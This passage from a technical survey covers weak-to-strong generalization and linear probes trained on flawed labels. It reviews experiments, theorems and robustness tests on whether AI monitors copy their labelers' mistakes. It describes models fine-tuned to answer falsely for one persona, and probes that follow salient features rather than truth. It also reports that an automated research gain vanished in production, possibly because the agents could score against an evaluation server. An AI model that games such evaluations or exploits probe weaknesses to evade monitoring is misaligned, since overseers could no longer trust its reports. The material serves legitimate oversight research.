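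Comparing the student with the ceiling model helps to show whether the student's errors are copied from the supervisor or come from a lack of knowledge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on 15 of OpenAI's language datasets, using supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters and students with 7 to 9 billion. The supervisors averaged 79.2% accuracy, the students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%, which gives a PGR of about 0.46.

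On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. It repeated the supervisor's mistake on the other 28.1%, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Some of that isn't copying, since a second model trained on true labels would also miss a few of these questions. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, so it also learned some things from the weak labels that the ceiling model hadn't learned from true labels.

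Goel and colleagues found that students gained most on tasks where their errors before training differed from the supervisor's. The correlation between error similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the accuracy gap between the two models. This is some reason to choose a labeler whose mistakes differ from those of the probed model.

### The confidence loss

OpenAI's most successful remedy on the language datasets was the confidence loss, the extra training term mentioned earlier. It replaces each label with a mixture:

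target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer is its current prediction, converted to 0 or 1 using a cutoff set so that exactly half of the examples in each batch get a 1. The weight α starts at 0, so the student first learns the task from the labels. Over the first fifth of training, α rises to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Suppose an answer is wrong, but the supervisor gives it only a 0.3 probability of being wrong while the student gives it 0.9. In logistic regression, training on an example shifts the student's score in proportion to the difference between prediction and target. That difference is normally 0.6, so this example shifts the score strongly towards the supervisor's mistake. With α at 0.75, the target becomes 0.825 and the difference shrinks to 0.075.

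The method can also strengthen a mistake the student has already learned. If the student's prediction had dropped to 0.4, and this was below the cutoff, the target would be 0.075, and training on the example would push the student towards the mistake about three times as hard as ordinary training would.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. Agreement with the supervisor fell, mostly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few settings, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, which happens only when the student repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training.

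The rule that half of the examples get a 1 suits OpenAI's datasets because they are balanced. A probe for rare events, such as dangerous requests, would need a different share of 1s, which OpenAI recommends estimating from the weak labels. A labeler that flags too many examples would then distort the cutoff as well as the labels.

A simpler idea is to train only on the labels in which the supervisor is most confident. OpenAI tried keeping the top 5% to 20%. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping when accuracy reached about 70% to 80%. Confident labels tend to be for easy examples, and training on those may not improve performance on hard ones, even when every label is correct. Models fine-tuned on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles improved on puzzles overall, but on hard ones they did no better than without fine-tuning.

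A more recent search for better methods reached a much higher PGR. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment on a chat dataset, with Qwen 1.5-0.5B-Chat as supervisor and Qwen 3-4B-Base as student. Two researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude agents then worked autonomously for five more days and reached 0.97. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research is already practical.

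The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement later disappeared in production. It also says the agents had access to an evaluation server, which presumably scored their attempts against true labels. Someone with only heuristic labels couldn't search for a method this way.

### Probes on weak labels

OpenAI repeated some of its language experiments with linear probes, which can't build new features as fine-tuning can. The supervisor was a probe on a small frozen model, and the student was a probe on a large one. Training ran for up to 200 passes with no penalty on large weights, and agreement with held-out weak labels determined when it stopped. The student probes improved on their supervisors in much the same pattern as fine-tuned students, although fine-tuning gave better results overall. Because probes are quick to train, OpenAI used them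 to try out new methods, including the confidence loss, which first showed promise in these probe experiments.

A second experiment measured the best score a probe can reach. The averages below are for a subset of the language datasets, where guessing scores 50%.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe with true labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a linear probe with true labels | 78% |
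| Fine-tuning with true labels | 82% |

The probes use only the model's final activations. Even with perfect labels, their accuracy was ten points below that of fine-tuning, so the final activations don't represent most of these tasks fully linearly. Weak labels lowered the accuracy of both methods.

The middle row shows that fine-tuning on flawed labels made the truth easier to read from the activations, closing 60% of the gap between the other two rows. The probes in that row were also noticeably more accurate than the outputs of the models fine-tuned on weak labels. A network can therefore reproduce some of its labeler's mistakes in its answers while its activations represent the truth better than before. OpenAI suggests fine-tuning on weak labels first and then training a probe. The best version in the table needs trusted labels to train the probe. Fine-tuning also changes the model,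 so anyone monitoring a deployed model this way would have to run a separate, fine-tuned copy.

Probes did well on images too. AlexNet, an image network from 2012, labeled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. OpenAI then trained linear probes on these labels, using features from two networks pretrained with DINO, which learns from unlabeled images.

| Network under the probe | AlexNet's accuracy | Probe with AlexNet's labels | Probe with true labels | PGR |
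|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The better network gave the more accurate probe but the lower PGR, because its ceiling was so much higher. PGR doesn't measure how many of AlexNet's mistakes the probes repeated, but the accuracies limit how many they could have repeated. AlexNet was wrong on 43.4% of the images, and the better probe's accuracy was 7.6 percentage points higher than AlexNet's. That probe must therefore have corrected at least 17% of AlexNet's mistakes, and more if it also got some images wrong that AlexNet got right.

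Conditions in this experiment favored recovery. The probes had only 40 photographs per category from which to learn AlexNet's systematic errors. AlexNet also computes different features from DINO, so by Li and Cai's reasoning the probes would probably reproduce only part of AlexNet's error.

### A replication in which probes did poorly

EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B as supervisor and Llama 3 8B as student. The fine-tuned student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that had room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI notes that OpenAI had also seen little effect for models of about this size.

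EleutherAI then trained two kinds of probe on the supervisor's predictions, using activations from layer 16 of the student's 32 layers. One was logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The other was a nearest-neighbor probe, which labels a new example according to the 50 training examples with the most similar activations. Both occasionally beat the fine-tuned student but did poorly on many datasets, and some of their PGR values were too low to fit on the graph.

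The probes didn't help with fine-tuning either. EleutherAI used them to remove the 10% of labels that differed most from the probes' predictions, and separately to relabel the whole training set. In both cases the student did worse than with the original weak labels. Having the fine-tuned student relabel its own training data for two rounds brought no consistent improvement, which agrees with the earlier analysis of retraining. EleutherAI adds that many rounds might lead the student to whatever function is most salient to it, even one unrelated to the task.

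### Why the probe results differ

The table compares the two studies with a later one, which the text below describes.

| Study | Labeler | Activations | Limit on fitting the labels | Result for probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, language | Probe on a smaller model | Final layer | Early stopping | Similar pattern to fine-tuning |
| EleutherAI | Fine-tuned smaller model | Layer 16 of 32 | Weight penalty or 50 neighbors | Poor on many datasets |
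| Yao and colleagues | Smaller language model | Frozen pretrained model | One pass through the data | Better than the labeler after enough pretraining |

Much of the disagreement may come from the labelers. OpenAI's student probes were supervised by another probe, while EleutherAI's were supervised by a fine-tuned model, which is harder to beat. In OpenAI's averages, a probe trained on true labels reaches 72% accuracy and a fine-tuned model reaches 82%. If a fine-tuned supervisor were 75% accurate on the same tasks, that probe would have a PGR of (72 − 75) / (82 − 75), or −0.43, even though it was not trained on weak labels. EleutherAI reports no results for probes trained on true labels, so its low PGR values could reflect either copying or the limits of probes. Small gaps between supervisor and ceiling may also have exaggerated the shortfall, as they did for Mallen and colleagues.

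Many practical probes are in a similar position. A judge that can search the web may be far more accurate than any probe on a small model, in which case the probe will score below the judge whether or not it copies the judge. The important measure is then how many of the judge's mistakes the probe repeats.

The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the difference. EleutherAI also tried earlier and later layers, and the middle ones worked slightly better. If anything, this suggests that OpenAI could have raised its 72% by using an earlier layer instead of the final one.

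Regularization doesn't seem to explain it either. EleutherAI had expected regularization to help. They reasoned that the weak labels fit the supervisor's rule better than they fit the truth, so something other than the labels must lead the student to the truth. A weight penalty, which favors salient features, would do this if the truth were more salient than the supervisor's rule. Zeinalpour and Najafi list heavier regularization among the advantages that theories attribute to the student. But logistic regression, "when it works at all", did best with a penalty of about 0.01, the value EleutherAI had already used. For the nearest-neighbor probe, averaging over more than 50 neighbors made results steadily worse on most datasets.

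How linearly a model represents the task seems more important. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this on copies of two open models saved during pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They froze each copy and trained a linear classifier on labels from a one-billion-parameter model. The tasks were to predict which of two replies was more harmless or more helpful.

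With the earliest checkpoints, including about the first 15 of Pythia, the student did worse than its labeler. Students trained from later checkpoints did better than the labeler, and then their performance leveled off. The checkpoints that represented the task most linearly also produced the best students. On the harmlessness task with Pythia, a linear probe's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' performance and predicted it better than the pretraining loss did.

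Much of this relationship is expected, because both measurements depend on what a linear classifier can read from the same activations. A probe that can't find the property with true labels won't find it with weak ones. The result supports training a probe on a small set of trusted labels before blaming the heuristic labels for poor performance. It also helps explain why fine-tuning succeeded on datasets where EleutherAI's probes failed, since fine-tuning can reorganize the activations.

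### When the labeler relies on a shortcut

A supervisor may have learned a shortcut from its own training data. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied this in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* They trained only a classifier on top of each frozen image network, so both supervisor and student were probes. In one dataset of bird photographs, only 5% of the birds appear against a background unusual for their type, so a classifier could learn to rely on the background instead of the bird.

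Liu and colleagues varied the share of such exceptions among the images that the supervisor labeled for the student. More exceptions helped the student when the supervisor had learned from balanced data. When the supervisor had learned from data with few exceptions, the student beat it if those images had equally few, but the advantage shrank as the share of exceptions rose to half.

This looks like the opposite of the usual remedy for shortcuts, which is to add examples where the shortcut and the property disagree. That remedy assumes the labels are correct. A supervisor that relies on the background will tend to mislabel these images, always with the label that matches the background. Raising their share from 5% to 50% gives the student ten times as many of these wrong labels to learn from. Before adding unusual examples to a probe's training set, it is therefore worth checking whether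 the labeler gets them right.

Liu and colleagues improved the results by retraining the student on only the examples where its predictions were most confident, using a loss that gives less weight to labels with low probability under the student's predictions. Accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons, by an average of 4% to 12% depending on the dataset. With a biased supervisor and balanced images, the confidence filter removed a disproportionate number of the exceptions. Many of their labels were probably wrong, so removing them helped the student. In the earlier camel example, removing rare images did harm because their labels were correct. OpenAI had tried the same kind of loss on its language tasks, without the filter, and found no improvement.

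### Whether future models will copy more easily

OpenAI's main caveat is that imitating the supervisors may have been unusually hard for its student models. Pretraining teaches a large model a lot about what people think and say, but little about the mistakes of one small model. A future model that learns from human labels may already have a salient representation of how a person would answer, mistakes included. Imitation would then be easy, and PGR could be much lower than in these experiments. In an extreme version of this, OpenAI wrote the weak label into the prompt, and PGR fell to almost zero.

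A second caveat is that the models' pretraining data probably included similar questions with good answers. Knowledge that people never wrote down may be harder to elicit. The DINO experiment partly addresses this second caveat, because those networks were pretrained without category labels. It doesn't address the first, because nothing in DINO's pretraining would have trained it to imitate AlexNet.

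The first caveat probably already applies to probes when the labeler is a language model, because the surface features that influence such judges tend to be salient in the activations. Recent models have also been trained on much text written by other language models, so they may represent what a typical judge would approve of. Larger students copied fewer errors in experiments where the supervisor's mistakes were obscure to the student, so that finding might not hold for these labelers.

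What the student has already learned may also become less useful for correcting the labels. Goel and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If a judge and the model under study both represent the same falsehood as true, the model's activations may contain nothing that would let a probe correct the label.

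## Theorems on when a student corrects its teacher

In these experiments, some students corrected many of the mistakes made by their teachers (the labelers), while others corrected very few. Several theorems give conditions under which a student must improve on its teacher. Most assume that the student fits a simple function to fixed features, so they apply better to probes than to fine-tuned models.

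### Misfit

Misfit is the average squared difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's on new examples. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit. Error here means the average squared difference from the truth. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. Linear probes satisfy this.
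- The truth is in the set.
- Training finds the member of the set closest to the teacher, as least squares does with unlimited data.

The proof treats functions as points in space. Write T for the teacher, S for the student and Y for the truth, |T − S|² for the average squared difference between two of them, and (T − S)·(Y − S) for the average product of two differences. Since the set is convex, it contains every point on the line from S to Y. Moving a small fraction λ of the way along that line changes the squared distance from the teacher to

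|T − S|² − 2λ(T − S)·(Y − S) + λ²|Y − S|²

S is already the closest point to T, so this can't be smaller than |T − S|². When λ is tiny, the last term is negligible, so (T − S)·(Y − S) can't be positive. Therefore

|T − Y|² = |T − S|² + |S − Y|² − 2(T − S)·(Y − S) ≥ |T − S|² + |S − Y|²

which rearranges to the theorem. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. If the student can express the teacher exactly, the closest point to T is T itself, so the misfit is zero and the student gains nothing.

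The "wrong or long" labeler produces these numbers. It mislabels 100 of 1,000 answers, so its squared error is 0.10. With x₁ = 1 for a wrong answer and x₂ = 1 for a long one, least squares on its labels gives the score 0.8x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.1. The probe's misfit is 0.04 and its error is 0.06. That error is 60% of the labeler's, which matches the share given by Li and Cai's formula because the theorem holds with equality for linear probes.

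However, a lower squared error doesn't guarantee better decisions. This probe scores long correct answers at 0.6 and short wrong ones at 0.9. The usual cutoff of 0.5 flags both, so the probe copies all of the labeler's mistakes despite having 40% less squared error. A cutoff of 0.75 recovers the property. For the labeler that flips the label of every long answer, squared error falls from 0.20 to 0.04, and the usual cutoff recovers the property.

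The assumption that the truth is in the set is often false for probes, as OpenAI's experiments with true labels showed. Charikar and colleagues extend the theorem to this case by adding an error term proportional to the square root of the best possible student's error. If that error is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, as large as the teacher's error in the example. Another added term accounts for limited data. It is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

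Charikar and colleagues trained linear students on frozen features to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat, using eight different teachers. The simple formula, teacher error minus misfit, correctly identified the student with the lowest true error. But all eight students had larger errors than the formula allows, by 0.04 to 0.17 on errors of about 1.1 to 1.2. Using the formula also requires knowing the teacher's true error, and measuring that requires trusted labels.

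A large misfit alone is not evidence that the student has improved on its teacher. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that a network with good features taught one with poor features, the misfit matched how much worse the student was than its teacher. Similarly, the third-feature probe in the earlier table disagrees with its labeler on 23% of answers and is less accurate than the labeler.

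Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to other losses, including the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression. Their student differs from an ordinary logistic probe in two ways. It has to minimize

KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where p is the student's probability and q is the teacher's. Ordinary training puts the label in the place of p and the student's output in the place of q. The order matters, because with a label of exactly 0 or 1 in the place of q, the divergence is infinite for any student probability between them. The theorem therefore covers probabilistic labels, such as those from a label model, but not the yes-or-no output of a keyword rule.

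The other difference is that logistic probes don't form a convex set, since the average of two S-shaped curves usually isn't a curve of the same form. The student therefore has to be a weighted average of several logistic probes, which adds an error term that shrinks as their number grows. In the experiments, about 100 probes were enough for the misfit to predict the gain well. The guarantee covers cross-entropy, so it doesn't solve the problem of the cutoff.

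### Expansion

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, avoid that problem by analyzing whether classifications are right or wrong. They explain two effects. In pseudolabel correction, the student is more accurate than its labels on the kinds of examples the teacher labels. In coverage expansion, the student also does well on examples where the teacher abstains.

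Their example is a rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and abstains on the rest. A student whose only inputs are word counts can give these two words large opposite weights and ignore all others. It then copies the rule perfectly but does no better than chance where the rule abstains. A student that uses sentence embeddings, which are vectors that summarize the meaning of a text, cannot copy the rule as easily, because a review's embedding is close to those of its paraphrases, whichever words they use.

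Suppose the rule mislabels one review but correctly labels nine paraphrases of it. A student that gives all ten the same label must disagree with either one of the rule's labels or nine, so training favors correcting the mistake. Lang and colleagues call examples such as paraphrases "neighbors", and a student is robust if it gives neighbors the same label.

The theorem puts a limit on c, the share of the teacher's mistakes that the student repeats. Consider one true class at a time, such as all the positive reviews, and let ε be the share that the teacher mislabels. The earlier formulas for agreement and accuracy give

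student's error = disagreement with the labels + ε(2c − 1)

Now take any sufficiently large group containing a share u of the correctly labeled examples. The data have expansion k if every such group has neighbors among at least a share ku of the mislabeled examples. If a fully robust student is right on a share u of the correctly labeled examples, it must also be right on their neighbors, so c is at most 1 − ku. The theorem requires the student to fit the labels well enough that u is at least 3/4. This gives

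student's error ≤ disagreement + ε(1 − 1.5k)

With ε = 0.1, k = 1 and 10% disagreement between student and teacher, the student's error is at most 5%. A perfect copy of the teacher would have no disagreement and an error of 10%, which violates the inequality whenever k is above zero. A fully robust student therefore can't copy such a teacher perfectly. A longer version of the theorem covers students that usually, but not always, give neighbors the same label.

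Lang and colleagues tested the rule on IMDb film reviews. Their student was a linear classifier on frozen sentence embeddings, which is very close to a probe. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs.

| True class | Rule's error | Student's error | Disagreement with rule | Measured expansion | Student's error where rule abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 12% | 0.85 | 16% |
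| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% | 0.50 | 29% |

By the formula for c, the student repeated about 14% of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews and 59% on positive ones. These figures are approximate because the worst error and the worst disagreement may come from different runs. Both are within the limits of 36% and 63% that the measured expansion implies. The probe therefore mostly recovered the property on negative reviews but mostly copied the rule on positive ones.

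Measuring expansion required true labels to identify the reviews the rule had mislabeled, and a paraphrase model and GPT-4 to generate neighbors. Finding the worst group of reviews is computationally intractable, so the researchers searched for bad groups by retraining the student on different samples. This search may have missed the worst group, so the true expansion could be lower than the table shows.

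For the "wrong or long" labeler, the result depends on what counts as a neighbor. If the neighbors of a long correct answer are other long correct answers, the labeler gets all of them wrong, so the expansion is zero. If the neighbors include shortened versions of the answer, the expansion can be high, but the probe must then give long and short versions the same label, which it won't do if it has learned to use length. Expansion protects best against isolated mistakes, such as those caused by a single word, and least against a bias that affects a whole region of the activations.

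The result for coverage expansion needs more structure. An unlabeled example must have both correctly and wrongly labeled neighbors, in about the same proportions as the labeled data. In the ideal case, with a fully robust student, its error on the unlabeled examples is at most

(disagreement − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

This is the earlier formula for random flips, solved for the true error. The mistakes among an unlabeled example's neighbors act like random noise. With ε = 0.10 and 14% disagreement, the limit on the true error is 5%. The theorem could apply to probes whose designers discard borderline cases, as McKenzie and colleagues did, but only if the discarded examples have enough neighbors among those kept.

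### Overlap density

Expansion requires mislabeled examples to have correctly labeled neighbors, but doesn't explain where those neighbors come from. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, propose that they are examples containing both an easy pattern, which the teacher can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can learn. Overlap density is the share of examples that contain both. The teacher labels these examples correctly because of the easy pattern, and the student can learn the hard pattern from them. The student can then recognize examples that contain only the hard pattern, which the teacher labels badly.

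Suppose a rule flags any answer that contains an impossible date. The model's activations also represent whether the model made the answer up, which the rule can't detect. Of 500 wrong answers, 100 only have an impossible date, 200 are only made up, and 200 have both problems. Another 500 answers are correct and have neither problem. The rule flags 300 answers, all of them wrong, and misses the 200 that are only made up.

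Two-thirds of the flagged answers are made up, compared with 200 of the 700 unflagged ones, or 29%. Difference in means therefore gives the made-up feature a weight of 0.38, compared with 1 for an impossible date. The 200 missed answers are labeled "correct", but they score 0.38 while the truly correct answers score 0, so the probe ranks every wrong answer above every correct one.

The probe does worse when the two features overlap less. Suppose only 50 answers have both features, and 250 have only an impossible date. The rule still flags 300 answers and is still 80% accurate, but only 17% of the flagged answers are made up. The weight becomes −0.12, so the probe ranks made-up answers below correct ones and its AUROC falls to 0.6. The weight changes sign when about 86 answers have both features.

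| Wrong answers with both features | Rule's accuracy | Weight on "made up" | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | −0.12 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 80% | 0.38 | 1 |

Shin and colleagues describe a similar progression in a simulation. With very little overlap, the student struggles with the hard pattern and may get worse at the easy one. As the overlap grows, the student improves rapidly and eventually performs almost as well as one trained on true labels. Extra overlap hardly changes the teacher's accuracy, so accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a teacher or dataset. The student can learn the hard pattern only from examples that contain both patterns, so if 0.1% of a million examples do, it has only 1,000 to learn from.

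The proof assumes that the teacher can't use the hard pattern and is much more reliable when the easy one is present. It then applies expansion, treating mislabeled hard examples as neighbors of correctly labeled examples that contain both patterns, so the student must still be robust.

They also propose a way to find overlapping examples without true labels. The method assumes that examples where the teacher has low confidence contain only the hard pattern, then looks for confidently labeled examples whose features have a large inner product with theirs. For a probe, the activations could serve as the features. But a keyword rule has no confidence score, and a biased judge may be most confident where it is wrong, in which case the method would select the wrong examples.

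### Students that fit every label

In the expansion-based explanation, a student corrects its teacher because it fails to fit the teacher's mistakes. However, a probe that has memorized every label, including the wrong ones, sometimes still does better than its teacher on new examples, which is called benign overfitting.

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) gives a simple example. The property is a number y, drawn from a bell curve with variance 1. The teacher's input is a noisy version of y in which y accounts for 60% of the variance, so the teacher's squared error is 0.40. The student's features are y itself and a very large number of faint random features, none related to the teacher's noise.

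The student uses the faint features to match every training label, so its training error is almost zero. On a new example, these features add up to almost nothing and the student outputs about 0.6y, for a squared error of 0.4², or 0.16. The misfit on new examples is 0.24, exactly the difference between the teacher's error and the student's, so the misfit theorem holds here even though the training misfit is almost zero. The student's remaining error comes only from scaling the scores down, so it ranks new examples almost perfectly.

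More generally, Xue and colleagues show that the student repeats only the teacher errors that its own strongest directions can express. This gives a way to estimate how much copying to expect without needing labels for the task. In experiments with 52 language models, the estimate was strongly correlated with the students' errors. Computing it requires the teacher's internal features, but a keyword rule has none, and companies don't usually share those of their models.

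Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study a more extreme case. Their teacher is barely better than chance, and the student fits every label and could represent the teacher exactly. The property stands out more strongly in the student's features than in the teacher's. With too few labels from the teacher, the student guesses at random, but above a threshold number its accuracy approaches 100%.

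Wu and Sahai write that these results apply to linear probes with enough more features than labels. The jump would be smaller in practice, because real properties rarely line up with the strongest directions in the activations. They also expect the student to imitate the teacher if the teacher relies on a direction that is moderately strong in the student's features. Answer length could easily be such a direction.

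Zeinalpour and Najafi prove that when a linear student and teacher use the same features, a student trained by least squares on the teacher's scores becomes identical to the teacher once there are as many labels as features (3,584 for the probe described at the start). With fewer labels, the student keeps only part of what the teacher learned, mostly in the directions where the features vary most. This helps if the teacher's errors lie mainly in the other directions. If the features vary equally in every direction, the student loses as much signal as error and can't improve on the teacher. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression, where the student copies the teacher in the directions the student learns and filters out noise in the rest.

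Oh and colleagues found both benign and harmful overfitting in the small network described earlier, whose linear teacher was 85.1% accurate. With 75 labels, the student fitted them all but did no better than the teacher. With 2,000, it fitted them and did better than the teacher. With 20,000, it became almost perfect, then got worse when trained for too long.

This decline probably happens because correctly labeled examples have little further effect on the weights once the student predicts them well, so the mislabeled ones cause most of the remaining change. The same explanation applies to logistic regression. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) cites a related result for random feature networks, where early stopping is essential when the student is much wider than its teacher. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*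 (2026) also relies on early stopping, and the teacher's errors there come only from its limited size.

### The Bayesian objection

These results all depend on something that keeps the student from learning the teacher's mistakes. The 2025 forum post *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (which shares its title with OpenAI's study) argues that this protection must eventually fail, because Bayesian updating will lead the student to imitate the teacher if it can represent the teacher's behavior and keeps receiving the teacher's labels. This is a version of the earlier argument for copying.

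Suppose a Bayesian student considers two explanations. Either the labels follow the "wrong or long" rule exactly, or they mark wrong answers with 10% random mistakes. The first explanation predicts every label with certainty, while under the second, each label takes an average of 0.47 bits to encode. Even if the student initially favors the second by a million to one, or about 20 bits, about 43 labels are enough on average to make the odds even.

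The objection attacks a different assumption in each explanation:

| Explanation | Assumption under attack |
|---|---|
| Misfit | The student can't express the teacher's function, so the misfit stays above zero |
| Expansion | The student gives neighboring examples the same label |
| Overlap density | The teacher's mistakes on examples without the easy pattern look like noise to the student |
| Benign overfitting | There are few enough labels relative to the number of features |

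The misfit theorem still holds in this limit, but it guarantees no gain. The expansion theorem no longer applies, because a strong enough student can tell a mislabeled example from its paraphrases. In the example with impossible dates, such a student could learn that the label is always "correct" when there is no impossible date, even if the answer is made up.

The post also acknowledges a gap in the argument. A student that can represent everything its teacher considers possible may still be unable to imitate the teacher. For example, a teacher that is unsure whether a coin always lands heads or always lands tails gives each outcome a 50% chance. Labels drawn independently from those predictions look like fair coin flips, which the student can't imitate unless it also considers a fair coin possible. The student may need to be much stronger than its teacher to be certain of imitating it.

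For a linear probe, unlimited data is a more realistic risk than unlimited expressive power. Wu and Wei's million labels per task amount to about 280 per weight. But more labels don't let a probe express new functions, so they wouldn't help it copy the labeler that flips long answers.

The post proposes giving each new label from the teacher less weight, so that the labels' total influence never exceeds a fixed amount. If all the labels together counted for at most 30 ordinary ones, the student in the calculation would still favor the second explanation by about 58 to 1, however many labels it received.

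Penalized logistic regression can already work in roughly this way. If the training objective is the average loss plus a fixed penalty on large weights, adding labels doesn't reduce the penalty's influence. If the objective uses the sum of the losses instead, the penalty matters less as the data grow. But a lasting limit of this kind also preserves any bias the student had before training. A penalized probe is biased toward the most salient features, which may include the length of the answer.

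## Probes tested where the property and its correlates separate

Researchers can expose a probe's bias toward salient features by testing it on a different kind of data from the training set, where the property no longer occurs with its usual correlates. Test data that resemble the training data don't reveal this bias. Most studies of this kind train on correct labels, so the probes' failures are not cases of copying the labeler. The failures still matter for heuristic labels, because a probe that fails when trained on correct labels is unlikely to do better when trained on flawed ones.

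### Quirky models

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve datasets to make 96 "quirky" models. These models answer correctly for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob. The errors follow rules much like those of a heuristic labeler. For Bob, a review is positive if it contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive words, and the capital of a region is its most populous city.

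The main probes were trained on the easiest quarter of the questions, in Alice's prompts and with correct labels. The correct answer and the model's own answer agree on these prompts, so the labels fit both equally well. They were tested on the hardest quarter of the questions in Bob's prompts, where the model's answers follow Bob's rule.

The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs. A contrast pair is two copies of a question, one followed by the answer "true" and the other by "false", and the probe uses the activations from both. On Bob's hard questions, the probe's AUROC for truth was 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered 75% of the gap. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89%. On hard questions, the share recovered ranged from 40% for science questions to 92% for the sentiment of reviews, excluding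 the datasets on capitals and authors, where the floor and ceiling were too close for a meaningful figure.

The results depended heavily on the layer. In middle layers, probes trained on Alice's prompts usually kept predicting the truth in Bob's. In later layers they sometimes predicted the model's false answers instead, as the ally-trained probes did in Jayabahu's game. Mallen and colleagues therefore suggest a way to choose a layer without examples of the model being wrong. On data like the training data, they take the earliest layer whose AUROC exceeds chance (0.5) by at least 95% as much as the best layer's does. If the best layer scores 0.90, that is the first layer to reach 0.88.

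These probes were trained only on correct labels. Their success shows that a direction for truth can generalize to harder questions and to prompts in which the model answers falsely, but it doesn't show that a probe can be right where its labeler is wrong.

Two other sets of probes in the study were trained on Bob's labels, and both appear to have copied the labeler. The first, which serves as the lower baseline, was trained in Bob's prompts and scored 0.53 against the truth. A probe trained on correct labels from the same final-layer activations scored about 0.86. The activations therefore encoded the truth, but the probe trained on Bob's labels learned something else. The second set was also trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, but was tested in Alice's. If these probes had learned to predict the model's upcoming answer, they would have switched to correct answers there. They did not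 follow the model's output, which suggests that they had learned Bob's rule itself.

This is a harsh test, though. A score of 0.53 for a probe that imitates Bob implies that his labels carry very little information about the truth on these questions, and most heuristic labels are far more accurate. Fine-tuning had also taught the models to apply Bob's rule, so probes could probably detect it more easily than they could detect a labeler's habits in an ordinary model.

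The truth may also have been unusually easy to recover because the models learned their quirks through brief fine-tuning that adjusted few weights. When the researchers updated all the weights instead, recovery for a difference-in-means probe fell from 68% to 57%.

### Features more salient than truth

The quirky models contain only one planted feature that a probe could mistake for truth, but real data may contain many, some of them more salient than truth itself. Canavan and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, using several methods that need no labels and one "easy-to-hard" probe. They trained that probe on statements that one number is larger than another, which anyone can label correctly, hoping it would find a general direction for truth.

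In the first test, each math problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the method had to pick the correct one. The researchers added a feature to one of the two solutions at random, so the feature was unrelated to correctness. When the prompt mentioned a professor who agreed with one solution, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues think agreement with a person is more salient than punctuation or tense.

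The second test was the one described earlier on political statements from LIAR, a fact-checking dataset in which political leaning and correctness are unrelated. Most methods, including the easy-to-hard probe, sorted the statements by leaning even when the prompt was about correctness. Results were similar for comments from a news site, where all methods but one tracked toxicity at least about as well as sexual explicitness, whichever of the two the prompt was about.

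The easy-to-hard result is the surprising one, because comparisons between numbers have no political leaning. The shortcut can't have entered through the training labels or the training examples. A likely explanation is a small overlap between directions. Let **u** be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose that in the political statements truth moves the activations by **a** and leaning moves them by **b**. The score of a statement is then

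y(**u**·**a**) + s(**u**·**b**)

where y and s are +1 or −1 for its truth and its leaning. If **u** has a cosine of 0.3 with **a** and only 0.1 with **b**, leaning still decides the ranking whenever **b** is more than three times as long as **a**. A direction learned from numbers probably fits truth in politics only loosely, so a strong enough rival can win through a slight overlap. An 8-billion-parameter model may also not know whether many of the statements are true, which would make **a** short.

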